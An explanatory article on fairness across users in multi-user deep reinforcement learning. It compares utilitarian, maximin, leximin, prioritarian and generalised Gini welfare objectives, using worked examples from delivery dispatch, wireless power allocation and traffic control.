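# Fairness across users in deep reinforcement learning

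## The problem of one controller serving several users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions bring in the most reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. Many of these systems serve more than one person. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) lists radio scheduling, video streaming, road traffic and recommendation among the applications. In such systems, one controller's decisions determine what every user gets. Researchers who work on fairness across users study how the controller should divide the benefit and how engineers can train it to do so.

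*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical logistics company that trains a program to maximise completed deliveries. Deliveries rise, but customers in some places complain that their service has become worse. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, and other places start missing deliveries.

*Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found the same kind of neglect in simulation. The study began from a 2016 dispute in which critics accused Amazon of excluding certain minority neighbourhoods from same-day delivery, and the company answered that those areas had few Prime members and were far from its warehouse. The study simulated one layout for each reason. In the first, a sparse district sent about 100 requests a day and a dense one about 400, with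 the depot midway between them. A neural network dispatched three vans and learned to accept as many requests as possible. It accepted 62% of the requests from the dense district and 5% of those from the sparse one. In the second layout, each district sent 250 requests, but the depot was inside one of them. The network accepted 66% of requests from the near district and 27% from the far one.

The reward had no term for the residents. A stop in the sparse district takes more driving, so a van can make more deliveries per hour elsewhere. Adding two vans narrowed the gaps but did not close them (78% against 59% in the first layout, 76% against 61% in the second). The disadvantage also grew during the day. From the second quarter of working hours onwards, customers in the worse-placed district were much less likely to get a delivery, so they did best to order early.

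### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. At every step the system is in a *state*, which for a dispatcher would include the time of day, the vans' planned routes and the new request. The program takes an *action*, either assigning the request to a van or refusing it. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the program receives a *reward*. In the simplest version of the delivery problem, the reward is 1 for accepting a request and 0 for refusing it.

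A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, either always the same action (a deterministic policy) or one drawn from a probability distribution (a randomised policy). There are usually far too many possible states to list in a table, so designers use a neural network. The delivery study used a small one, with two hidden layers of 50 units. For each request, the network estimated the total reward to come for each van the dispatcher could choose and for refusing the request. The dispatcher normally took the option with the highest estimate.

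The *return* is the reward that accumulates over a run. Designers often discount it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. For a system that runs indefinitely, the long-run average reward per step is often a more natural measure. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) covers both. Both measures vary from run to run, because requests arrive at random and the policy may also choose actions at random. Standard training therefore maximises the *expected* return, the average over all possible runs.

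### One reward for each user

A single reward number leaves no trace of who received the benefit. Fan and colleagues give the smallest possible illustration: by the sum, a policy that yields 10 to one user and 0 to another beats a policy that yields 4 to each. To make the distribution visible, the designer replaces the single number with a *reward vector*, which has one component for each of n users:

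R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), R₂(s, a), …, Rₙ(s, a))

A user may be a person or a group, such as a district. With two districts, accepting a request from the first gives the reward (1, 0), accepting one from the second gives (0, 1), and refusing a request gives (0, 0). Each component adds up over the run as a single reward would, so with n users a policy π has a vector of expected returns, J(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π)).

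With the vector, someone has to choose how to combine the users' results, which were previously added up implicitly in the reward. The vector does not ensure fairness by itself. A *welfare function* is a formula that combines the users' returns into one score for the whole group, and the sum is one of many such functions.

Suppose one policy gives two users expected returns of (10, 0) and another gives them (0, 10). A controller that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to pick between the policies has expected returns of (5, 5). With a biased coin, it can reach any other point on the line segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The same method works for any two policies, so the set of reachable expected return vectors is *convex*, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

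*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the stronger result that, with finitely many states and actions, the reachable return vectors form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides. For any policy, let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. User i's expected return is the sum of μ(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in μ. The possible values of μ form a polytope because they are defined by a finite list of linear conditions, roughly that the visits to a state match the arrivals there. The corners of this polytope of μ values correspond to deterministic policies. A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the reachable return vectors form one as well. The controller does not need the coin at the start of the run, since a policy that randomises afresh in each state, looking only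 at that state, can reach every point.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the matching result for long-run averages, provided that every policy of this kind eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. It also shows that policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope of frequencies differ in just one state, so a compromise between two neighbours needs random choice only in that state. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had already noted that a designer who permits randomising can find the deterministic policies on the outer surface and reach the rest by mixing them.

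Convexity helps with training because many fair welfare functions are concave, and a concave function on a convex set has no local maxima that fall short of the global maximum. Using a neural network weakens this guarantee somewhat, since the network can represent only some of the possible policies and its parameters may still be hard to optimize. These results also apply only to average returns. In the coin-toss example, the expected returns are (5, 5), but in every run one user gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

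### Three conditions on a fair choice

Siddique and colleagues require a fair solution to meet three conditions from welfare economics. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three conditions to define fairness.

The first is efficiency, or *Pareto optimality*. One return vector dominates another if it gives every user at least as much and some user strictly more. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated policy, since some user could get more without any other user getting less. But the condition is weak. Grand-Clément shows that any policy that maximises a weighted sum of returns, with all weights positive, is Pareto optimal. This includes the unweighted total, so a dispatcher that truly maximised deliveries would be Pareto optimal even if it accepted almost nothing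 from one district.

Impartiality, or *equal treatment of equals*, means that the score stays the same if two users swap their returns, so (12, 1) and (1, 12) are equally good. Siddique and colleagues explicitly assume that the users are equals. If users have different claims, the designer can rescale the returns before scoring them. In *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) give the example of a customer who pays twice as much as another. They divide what each customer receives by what each is entitled to and compare the ratios, so a two-thirds share for the first customer is perfectly fair.

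The third condition, the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, matters most. Under this principle, moving benefit from a better-off user to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. For example, going from (10, 2) to (8, 4) is an improvement even though the total stays at 12. The formal version allows any transfer smaller than the gap between the two users. Transferring more than half the gap makes them change places, but impartiality makes the outcome equivalent to that of a smaller transfer.

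The principle applies only to transfers that leave the total benefit unchanged, and a controller can seldom make one. A van that drives out to the sparse district for one delivery may miss two or three in the dense one. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much total benefit the controller should give up for a gain to the worse-off user, and none of the three conditions specifies an amount.

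### Measures of inequality

One shortcut is to measure how unequal the users' returns are and reduce that inequality. Three measures are common in the literature. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the users' returns, assumed nonnegative, and let ū be their mean.

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² ) / ū

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) gives a version with n − 1 in place of n, which makes little difference when there are many users.

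The *Gini index* compares every pair of users, as in the formula that *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses to compare learning methods:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ uᵢ)

It is 0 when all users have the same and rises to 1 − 1/n when one user has everything.

*Jain's index* runs the other way, from 1/n when one user has everything up to 1 at perfect equality:

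Jain = (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ uᵢ²)

Jain and colleagues illustrate their fairness index by dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people get two dollars each and the others get nothing, it is 0.1, which one can read as "fair to 10% of the people". This second division has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 3 and a Gini index of 0.9. Jain's index equals 1/(1 + CV²), so it ranks outcomes for a given set of users from most to least fair in the same order as the CV does. Jain and colleagues preferred their index because a number between 0 and 1 is easier to interpret than one with no upper limit.

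All three measures depend on what the designer counts as a return. Jain and colleagues describe a simplified computer network that limits how many data packets each user may have in transit at once. Response times are equal for all users whatever their limits, so the index for response time is 1. Throughput is proportional to a user's packets in transit, so if some users may have three times as many as others, the index for throughput can drop to 0.75. The delivery study compared acceptance rates for a similar reason, since a count of deliveries would have made the district with 400 requests look favoured even under equal treatment.

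As diagnostic tools the indices are useful. *FairTest* (2026), a method that searches for failures in systems of several learning agents, counts a run as unfair when Jain's index for the agents' rewards is at or below a chosen threshold. As goals they are poor, because they contain no information about how much there is to share. Two users with 0.01 each score exactly as well as two users with 100 each. Chen and colleagues point out that a delivery company can achieve equality trivially by serving nobody, and Reuel and Ma give the same reason for listing efficiency alongside the other two conditions. (At exactly zero for everyone the formulas divide by zero, but any equal amount above that, however small, earns a perfect score.)

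The delivery simulations contain a less extreme case. In the layout with the sparse district, Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule that, after the first half hour, refused requests from any district where the accepted share had reached 30%. Both districts ended up with 28% of their requests accepted, and there were about 140 deliveries a day. A network given extra reward for serving whichever district was furthest behind reached 46% and 47%, with about 233 deliveries. Both districts did far better under the network, but the simple rule has the smaller spread on the rounded figures, so a designer who looked only at inequality would have to prefer it.

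The three indices respect impartiality and the Pigou-Dalton principle, but they can conflict with efficiency by rating an outcome as worse when one user gains and no one loses. If two users have 4 each and one of them rises to 5 while the other stays at 4, Jain's index falls from 1 to about 0.99.

### Other meanings of fairness

Two related lines of research use "fairness" in other senses. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, study fairness among actions. In any state, the algorithm must not choose one action with a higher probability than another unless the first has a higher long-term reward. Their example is a firm that may not favour one pool of applicants unless hiring from it serves the firm better in the long run. The reward is the firm's, and some reward-maximising policy always meets the condition, so a dispatcher could meet it and still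 accept only 5% of a district's requests. Work on classification, for instance in hiring, often compares demographic groups instead. Statistical parity, as *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) states it, requires the favourable decision to be equally probable in each group. This constrains the rates of decisions, whereas fairness across users concerns the benefit each user accumulates and may rank an unequal outcome above an equal one.

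### Four policies for two users

Suppose that a controller serves two users and that its designers have four policies to choose from, with these expected returns:

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| P2 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| P3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| P4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

None of the four dominates another, because each step down the table makes user 1 worse off and user 2 better off. No random mixture of them dominates any of the four either. For example, a coin toss between P1 and P3 gives (9.5, 2.5), which is worse than P2 for user 1 and no better for user 2.

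Impartiality and the Pigou-Dalton principle don't settle the choice either. Under the three conditions, only three kinds of change count as improvements or as neutral: raising somebody's return, swapping two users, and moving benefit from the better-off user to the worse-off one. None of these lowers the total or the smaller of the two returns. But each step down the table lowers the total, and each step up lowers the smaller return. So no series of these changes leads from one of the four policies to another, and somebody who accepts all three conditions may still pick any of them.

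To choose between policies that favour different users, designers need a criterion for how much total benefit to give up for a gain to the user who has less. The four main positions in the literature are maximising the total across users, giving most weight to the worst-off, balancing proportional gains across users, and treating fairness as a constraint on an otherwise ordinary objective.

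## Maximising the total across users

The utilitarian objective is to choose the policy π with the largest sum of expected returns:

maximise J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₙ(π)

With a fixed number of users, maximising the total return leads to the same policy as maximising the average. A unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. A variant gives each user a fixed weight wᵢ and maximises Σᵢ wᵢJᵢ(π). Many systems maximise a total only because an engineer added up deliveries or data rates without considering the users separately, but the economist John Harsanyi gave a serious argument for this kind of objective in 1955.

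### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A policy is a prospect in this sense, since its returns vary from run to run. Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, in which each outcome has a number, its *utility*, and the better of two prospects is the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises as follows:

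1. The ranking of prospects for the group as a whole obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking of prospects for each individual.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The group therefore ranks options by the sum of the individuals' expected utilities, on suitably chosen scales. If the scales are already fixed, the sum may need weights.

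Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain with fruit why the result is a sum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance in both lotteries, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. If W is the group's utility and two coconuts count as zero, then

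½ W(apple, strawberry) = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides gives the value of pleasing both people as the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. The third premise also makes the value of pleasing each person alone depend on that person's own utility. If it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being, the weights must be equal.

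Using a different function of the users' expected utilities therefore means rejecting a premise. Peter Diamond rejected the first because it gives no value to tossing a coin to decide who gets something that two people cannot share. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

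### Diminishing returns

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, while a controller's rewards usually count deliveries, bits or minutes. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown utility to be the same thing as well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with two outcomes for two people, one where each has 5 units of well-being and one where they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same in both, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and about 3.2 in the unequal one. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale until decision theory supplied one, so it is legitimate to use utility as the scale.

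For an engineer, the dispute is about how much each further unit benefits a user. By Harsanyi's argument, adding up raw deliveries is right only if a resident would value five certain deliveries the same as a coin toss between ten and none. Most people would take the five, so their utility is *concave*, meaning that each further delivery is worth less than the one before. Adding up utilities therefore already favours users who have little. In the running example, P1 has the highest raw total, but if utility is the square root of the return, P2 has the highest total utility (4.74, against 4.46 for P1, 4.65 for P3 and 4.24 for P4).

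This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians ignore distribution, but a worse-off user gets priority only because an extra unit does them more good. If giving that user the extra unit takes three times as much driving, maximising the total may still mean serving somebody else.

### One reward again

The technical case for the total is simpler. The weighted rewards add up to a single reward:

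R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

An expected sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the expected return from this reward is exactly Σᵢ wᵢJᵢ(π). Engineers can then use Bellman's equation, on which most standard methods rest:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation. The equation works because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the controller can ignore them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes from this that, for any fixed weights, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even when policies may also randomise and use memory.

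No other criterion has this advantage in full. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as a criterion does, then a weighted sum of the users' rewards also gives that order. For instance, maximin reduces to a single reward only if the same user is worst off under every policy. The result concerns the whole ranking, since some reward can always make a given deterministic policy optimal, but the designer would already have to know the policy to construct that reward.

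Even maximising the sum requires all users to discount the future at the same rate. Pitis gives an example with two interests, play and work. Each step of play is worth 0.5 to the first, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3 to the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever has a total value of 3.00, and playing once before working forever has the highest total, 3.20. But at the next step, the same calculation still favours playing once before working. A controller that recalculates at every step therefore plays forever, for a total of 1.00.

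Diminishing returns can also remove the advantage. If each delivery gives a reward of 1 and utility is the square root of a user's return over the whole run, four deliveries are worth 2. Taking the square root of each reward separately makes them worth 4, so there are no diminishing returns. To apply the square root to the whole return, a designer has to let the controller keep track of what each user has already received, or use a different training method.

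### Fairness without a fairness term

Sometimes the diminishing returns occur within each step, and then an ordinary reward captures them. Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, simulated a base station that gives each of three or five users 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts of transmission power at every step. Each user's channel quality hᵢ varied at random between 0.1 and 1. With pᵢ for user i's power, the reward was

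r = Σᵢ log₂(1 + pᵢhᵢ) − 0.1 Σᵢ pᵢ

The logarithm is the user's data rate, so the reward is total throughput minus a penalty for power, with no fairness term. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with Jain's index calculated at each step and then averaged.

| Method | Jain's index, 3 users | Jain's index, 5 users | Throughput, 3 users | Throughput, 5 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0.738 | 0.649 | 2.719 | 3.661 |
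| Deep Q-network with two standard improvements | 0.845 | 0.729 | 3.269 | 4.454 |
| Q-learning with a table | 0.817 | not run | 3.096 | not run |
| Neural contextual bandit | 0.920 | 0.909 | 4.008 | 6.685 |
| Fixed equal power (2 watts each) | 0.910 | 0.898 | 3.067 | 5.121 |
| Random power | 0.669 | 0.642 | 2.222 | 3.707 |

Only the contextual bandit, a network that predicts just the immediate reward of each action, was fairer than fixed equal power. The other learners were less fair than equal power, and with five users the plain deep Q-network was barely fairer than random choice. All users had statistically identical channels, and the user who did badly changed from one training run to the next, so the unfairness arose because the networks had learned to favour some users arbitrarily, not because of the objective.

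Iradukunda and colleagues attribute the fairness that did emerge to the curve of the logarithm. They argue that raising a low rate adds more to the reward than raising a high one, and call this the standard proportional-fairness argument. But proportional fairness adds up the logarithms of users' rates, whereas here the logarithm is the formula for the rate itself. Extra power therefore brings diminishing returns, but a unit of throughput counts the same for every user.

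The first simulation also had almost no conflict between users, because one user's power did not reduce another's rate and there was no shared limit on power. With a penalty of 0.1 per watt, 3 watts is the best choice for every user at every channel quality, and judging by its energy figures, the bandit learned to choose almost exactly that. The study's comparison with *water-filling* is a better test. This classical formula divides a fixed amount of power to maximise total throughput, so it gives more power to users with better channels, where a watt carries more data. With three users and the same 9 watts, water-filling raised throughput from 4.008 to 4.119 and lowered Jain's index from 0.920 to 0.813.

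In a harder version, the users' signals interfered with one another and channel quality varied more widely. The bandit's index dropped to 0.333, the lowest possible value for three users, because one user got everything at each step. Fixed equal power scored 0.671. The bandit's throughput (1.770) is what a policy would achieve by always giving 3 watts to the user with the best channel at that moment. If the bandit did this, the three users took turns and received about the same over time, since their channels were alike on average. A user far from the base station would seldom have the best channel, so the same reward could leave that user with almost nothing.

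### Adjusting the weights by hand

In the running example, P1 has the largest total but gives user 2 only 1 of the 13 units. An engineer who objects to this split can raise user 2's weight. If user 1 has weight 1 and user 2 has weight w, P1 has the highest weighted total when w is below 4/3, P2 when w is between 4/3 and 2, P3 when it is between 2 and 5, and P4 when it is above 5. Raising w from 2.1 to 4.9 therefore changes nothing, while raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 replaces P2 with P3, which gives user 1 three fewer units and user 2 one and a half more.

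These thresholds depend on which policies are available. Suppose the engineer chooses w = 1.5 to get P2, and then a road closure makes P2 impossible. The best policy at that weight is now P1, so user 2 drops from 2.5 to 1 even though the weights haven't changed.

The jumps can be much larger. For example, three deterministic policies might have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). When w is just below 1, user 1 gets everything, and when it is just above 1, user 2 does. Fan and colleagues imagine a similar problem at a logistics company, where giving some places extra weight caused neglect in others. No weight selects (4, 4), although neither of the other two policies dominates it. Weng (2019), in another paper called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that weighted sums give little control over the trade-off and miss some undominated solutions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*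 (2024) confirms the second point for deterministic policies.

However, tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme policies gives average returns of (5, 5), which dominate (4, 4). As *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the set of achievable returns is convex, so every Pareto-optimal point is optimal for some set of weights. But at w = 1 the coin toss only ties with (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the objective doesn't steer training towards it.

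A penalty for departing from a reference policy can break such ties. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that with such a penalty, and under some regularity conditions, the best policy shifts smoothly as the weight changes. The rate of change is very uneven, so a small change in weight moves the outcome a long way in some ranges, while a large change hardly moves it in others. Their method estimates this rate and picks weights that space the outcomes evenly. This requires solving the problem for a series of weights, and someone still has to choose among the resulting policies.

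### Compensation outside the system

Utilitarians can also reply that the controller should produce the largest total and leave distribution to refunds, discounts or taxes. This reply is very strong if users can transfer benefit to each other without loss. Under P1, user 1 could give user 2 4 of their 12 units, which leaves (8, 5) and makes both better off than under P3 or P4. A transfer of 1.75 gives (10.25, 2.75), which is better for both than P2.

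Some of what is transferred is lost in practice. To match P3, user 1 can give up at most 5 units and user 2 needs 3, so at least 60% of what user 1 gives up must reach user 2. To match P2, at least 75% must. Someone must also be able to identify the losers, know roughly what they lost, and be authorised and willing to pay them. A delivery company has its customers' addresses and could cut fees in a badly served district, and a mobile operator could lower a bill. Compensation is much harder at a traffic light. Weng found that a network trained to minimise the average wait at a simulated eight-lane junction left the lanes with unequal waits, and a city has no practical way to pay the drivers in the slow ones.

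If nobody pays, user 2 still has 1 unit, and the possibility of compensation doesn't help them. If payment is practical, someone must still decide whether user 2 should end up with 2.75, 5 or some other amount. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such distributional questions require comparing one person's well-being with another's, so whoever sets the refunds has to make that choice instead of the engineer.

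## Giving most weight to the worst-off users

Utilitarians give a worse-off user priority only when an extra unit does that user more good. Other philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even if the benefit is no larger. The best-known arguments for this come from John Rawls and from philosophers called prioritarians.

### Rawls's argument

Rawls, an American political philosopher, asked which principles people would choose for their society without knowing their place in it. One rule for such a choice is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin rational under three conditions. First, the choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. Second, they can accept the worst outcome of the option maximin picks and care relatively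 little about getting more than that. Third, every other option could leave them with an outcome they could not accept.

Rawls argued that choosing the basic principles of a society meets these conditions, because the choice is final, it affects people's whole lives, and a society that maximised utility might sacrifice some people's basic liberties. Harsanyi answered that people who know nothing about their future position should treat all positions as equally likely, and would then choose the highest average utility. Maximin can also lead to absurd choices. In a version of an example from Rawls, it prefers a lottery that pays 0.01 or 1 to one that pays 0 or 100. Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor general rule, but caution makes sense if a person needs the 0.01 to survive.

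Few controllers face stakes like these, since a company can retrain its dispatcher and most people can live with a missed delivery. Rawls himself needed more than the maximin rule to justify his *difference principle*, which requires economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a supplement to the same entry, explains why. A society could guarantee basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and maximise average utility beyond that. Nobody there would face an unacceptable outcome, so the case for extreme caution disappears.

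His main argument was reciprocity, the idea that people who are better off should not gain at the expense of those who have less. This argument applies more easily to a controller. In the running example, P4 gives each user 4.5 units. Moving to P3 gives user 1 another 2.5 units and takes half a unit from user 2, who then has less than user 1. Rawls intended the principle for people who all contribute to a shared economy, so it is a better fit for customers whose fees jointly pay for the vans than for strangers at a traffic light.

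### Priority by level and priority by rank

Prioritarians hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. They do not think inequality is bad in itself. If inequality were bad in itself, a disaster that made the better-off poorer and helped nobody would be an improvement in one respect, which many people find hard to believe. Jain's index has the same defect, because it can rise when better-off users lose and nobody gains.

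The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Relative Priority* distinguishes two versions of the view. In the version that Derek Parfit made famous, priority depends on a person's absolute level. This version applies a concave function to each person's well-being and then adds up the results, so raising somebody from 100 to 200 has the same moral value whatever other people have. The utilitarian calculation with square roots looks similar, but its curve describes how much good a delivery does someone, while Parfit's curve applies after that good has been measured.

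Buchak defends weighting people's well-being by rank, with the most weight on the worst-off. Suppose Ann has 200 units of well-being, Bob 100 and Cecil 300, and the alternative is 200 for each. With weights of 5 for the worst-off person, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the best-off, the unequal outcome scores 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400 and the equal one scores 1,800. Buchak compares this to judging a chain mainly by its weaker links, even though no link gets weaker because another is strong.

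In one of her arguments against Parfit's version, she imagines that Ann is the only person in the world. Going from 100 to 200 benefits Ann as much as going from 200 to 300. A stranger who cares only about Ann should have equally strong reasons to help her with either, yet Parfit's version makes the first reason stronger. Parfit's version also requires a meaningful zero point for well-being, while ranking people requires only comparisons.

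A drawback of priority by rank is that a third person can change the right choice between two options for two others, even if that person fares the same under both. Suppose the options are 125 for Ann and 200 for Bob, or 100 for Ann and 300 for Bob. If Cecil has 150 either way, the first option scores higher under Buchak's weights, by 1,275 to 1,250. If Cecil has 0 either way, the second scores higher, by 600 to 575, because Ann is no longer the worst-off. Buchak replies that the good of Ann and Bob is a different matter from the good of all three, and that somebody must decide whose good is at issue. The designer of a controller makes that decision by listing the users in the reward vector. If service to one listed district collapses for reasons the controller can't affect, the best division between the others may change.

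### Maximin and leximin

As a training objective, maximin is

maximise minᵢ Jᵢ(π)

In the running example, maximin picks P4, where the smaller return is 4.5. But the objective contains only the lowest return, so maximizing it can forgo gains to other users. Suppose a fifth policy gave 4.5 units to user 1 and 9 to user 2. It would dominate P4, but the two would score equally under maximin. The problem is worse when one user's return will always be low. If the roads to a remote district allow only one delivery a day, then once the district gets that delivery, the objective does not depend on what happens in the other districts, as long as the remote district remains the worst off.

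Weng points out that maximin therefore fails the efficiency condition and the Pigou-Dalton principle. Moving 3 units of benefit from the best-off user to the middle one, which changes (1, 2, 9) to (1, 5, 6), leaves the maximin score at 1.

The usual fix is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off users first, then the second-worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Leximin ranks the fifth policy above P4 and (1, 5, 6) above (1, 2, 9), and it meets all three conditions. However, it differs from maximin only when the worst-off users are tied. Weng notes that leximin still ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100) and calls this debatable. With a thousand users, 999 of them would each give up 99 units so that one could gain one unit. That may be right if the one user would otherwise starve, but it is hard to defend when only minutes of waiting at a junction are at stake.

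### The generalised Gini function

A less extreme approach gives lower returns more weight without letting the lowest one decide everything. The *generalised Gini function*, which goes back to Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, has the same form as Buchak's rule. Sort the users' returns from lowest to highest and call them u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎. Then choose weights w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0 that add up to 1, and calculate

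G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

Siddique and colleagues use this function because it meets all three of their conditions. It is efficient because every weight is positive, and raising one user's return raises at least one entry in the sorted list without lowering any. It is impartial because sorting removes the users' identities.

For the Pigou-Dalton principle, it helps to rewrite the function. Let Lₖ be the sum of the k lowest returns. Then

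G(u) = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Every coefficient is positive because the weights decrease. A Pigou-Dalton transfer raises at least one of these sums and lowers none, so the score goes up. With two users and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula becomes 0.2 times the smaller return plus 0.4 times the total, which is a compromise between maximin and the utilitarian objective.

Another way to calculate the score is to compute the weighted sum for every possible assignment of the weights to the users and take the smallest. For P1, giving user 1 the weight 0.6 yields 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.6, and giving it to user 2 yields 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4, so the score is 5.4. This works for any number of users because, whenever the larger of two weights is on the larger of two returns, swapping the weights lowers the sum. The smallest sum therefore has the largest weight on the lowest return,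 the next largest on the next lowest, and so on.

A minimum of weighted sums is always concave, which makes the function easier to optimise (a later section covers training).

Sorting also removes a weakness of fixed weights. Suppose the controller could also reach (1, 12), the mirror image of P1. An engineer who had permanently given user 2 the weight 0.6 would get that policy, with a weighted total of 7.6, and it would neglect user 1. The generalised Gini function gives it 5.4, the same as P1. The function can also score a random choice between policies above any of the deterministic ones. In the earlier example with deterministic policies at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), each policy scores 4 with these weights, but a coin toss between the first two scores 5, whereas a fixed weighted sum gave only a tie.

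### Choosing the weights

The weights determine how close the function is to the total or to maximin. The function approaches the average return as the weights become equal, and maximin as w₁ approaches 1 and the others approach 0. If each weight is overwhelmingly larger than the next, it approaches leximin. The table shows the scores in the running example.

| Weight on lower return | Weight on higher return | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Choice |
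|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 | P1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | P2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | P2 or P3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.38 | 4.75 | 4.5 | P3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.25 | 4.3 | 4.5 | P4 |

With two users, the ratio of the weights sets how much the better-off user may lose for each unit the worse-off user gains. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the limit is 1.5 units. In moving from P1 to P2, user 1 loses 2 units and user 2 gains 1.5, a loss of 1.33 per unit gained, so the move is worth making. In moving from P2 to P3, user 1 loses 3 units for the same gain, a loss of 2 per unit gained, so the move isn't worth making.

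The philosophical arguments support decreasing weights but do not establish how steeply they should decrease. One option is to use the weights that Buchak notes correspond to the ordinary Gini index, which are in the proportions 1, 3, 5 and so on, with the largest for the worst-off. The score is then the average return multiplied by one minus that index. For two users the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and P3 scores highest.

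Another option is to halve the weight at each rank, which *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) describes as usual practice. With two users this gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and P2 ties with P3. With many users, the halving rule and the ordinary Gini weights differ greatly. For the 16 computers in one of the paper's simulations, halving gives the worst-off computer about half of the weight and 32,768 times as much as the best-off. The ordinary Gini weights give it about 12% of the weight and 31 times as much as the best-off. A designer who carries the halving rule over from a two-user problem to 16 users has moved most of the way to leximin, perhaps without intending to.

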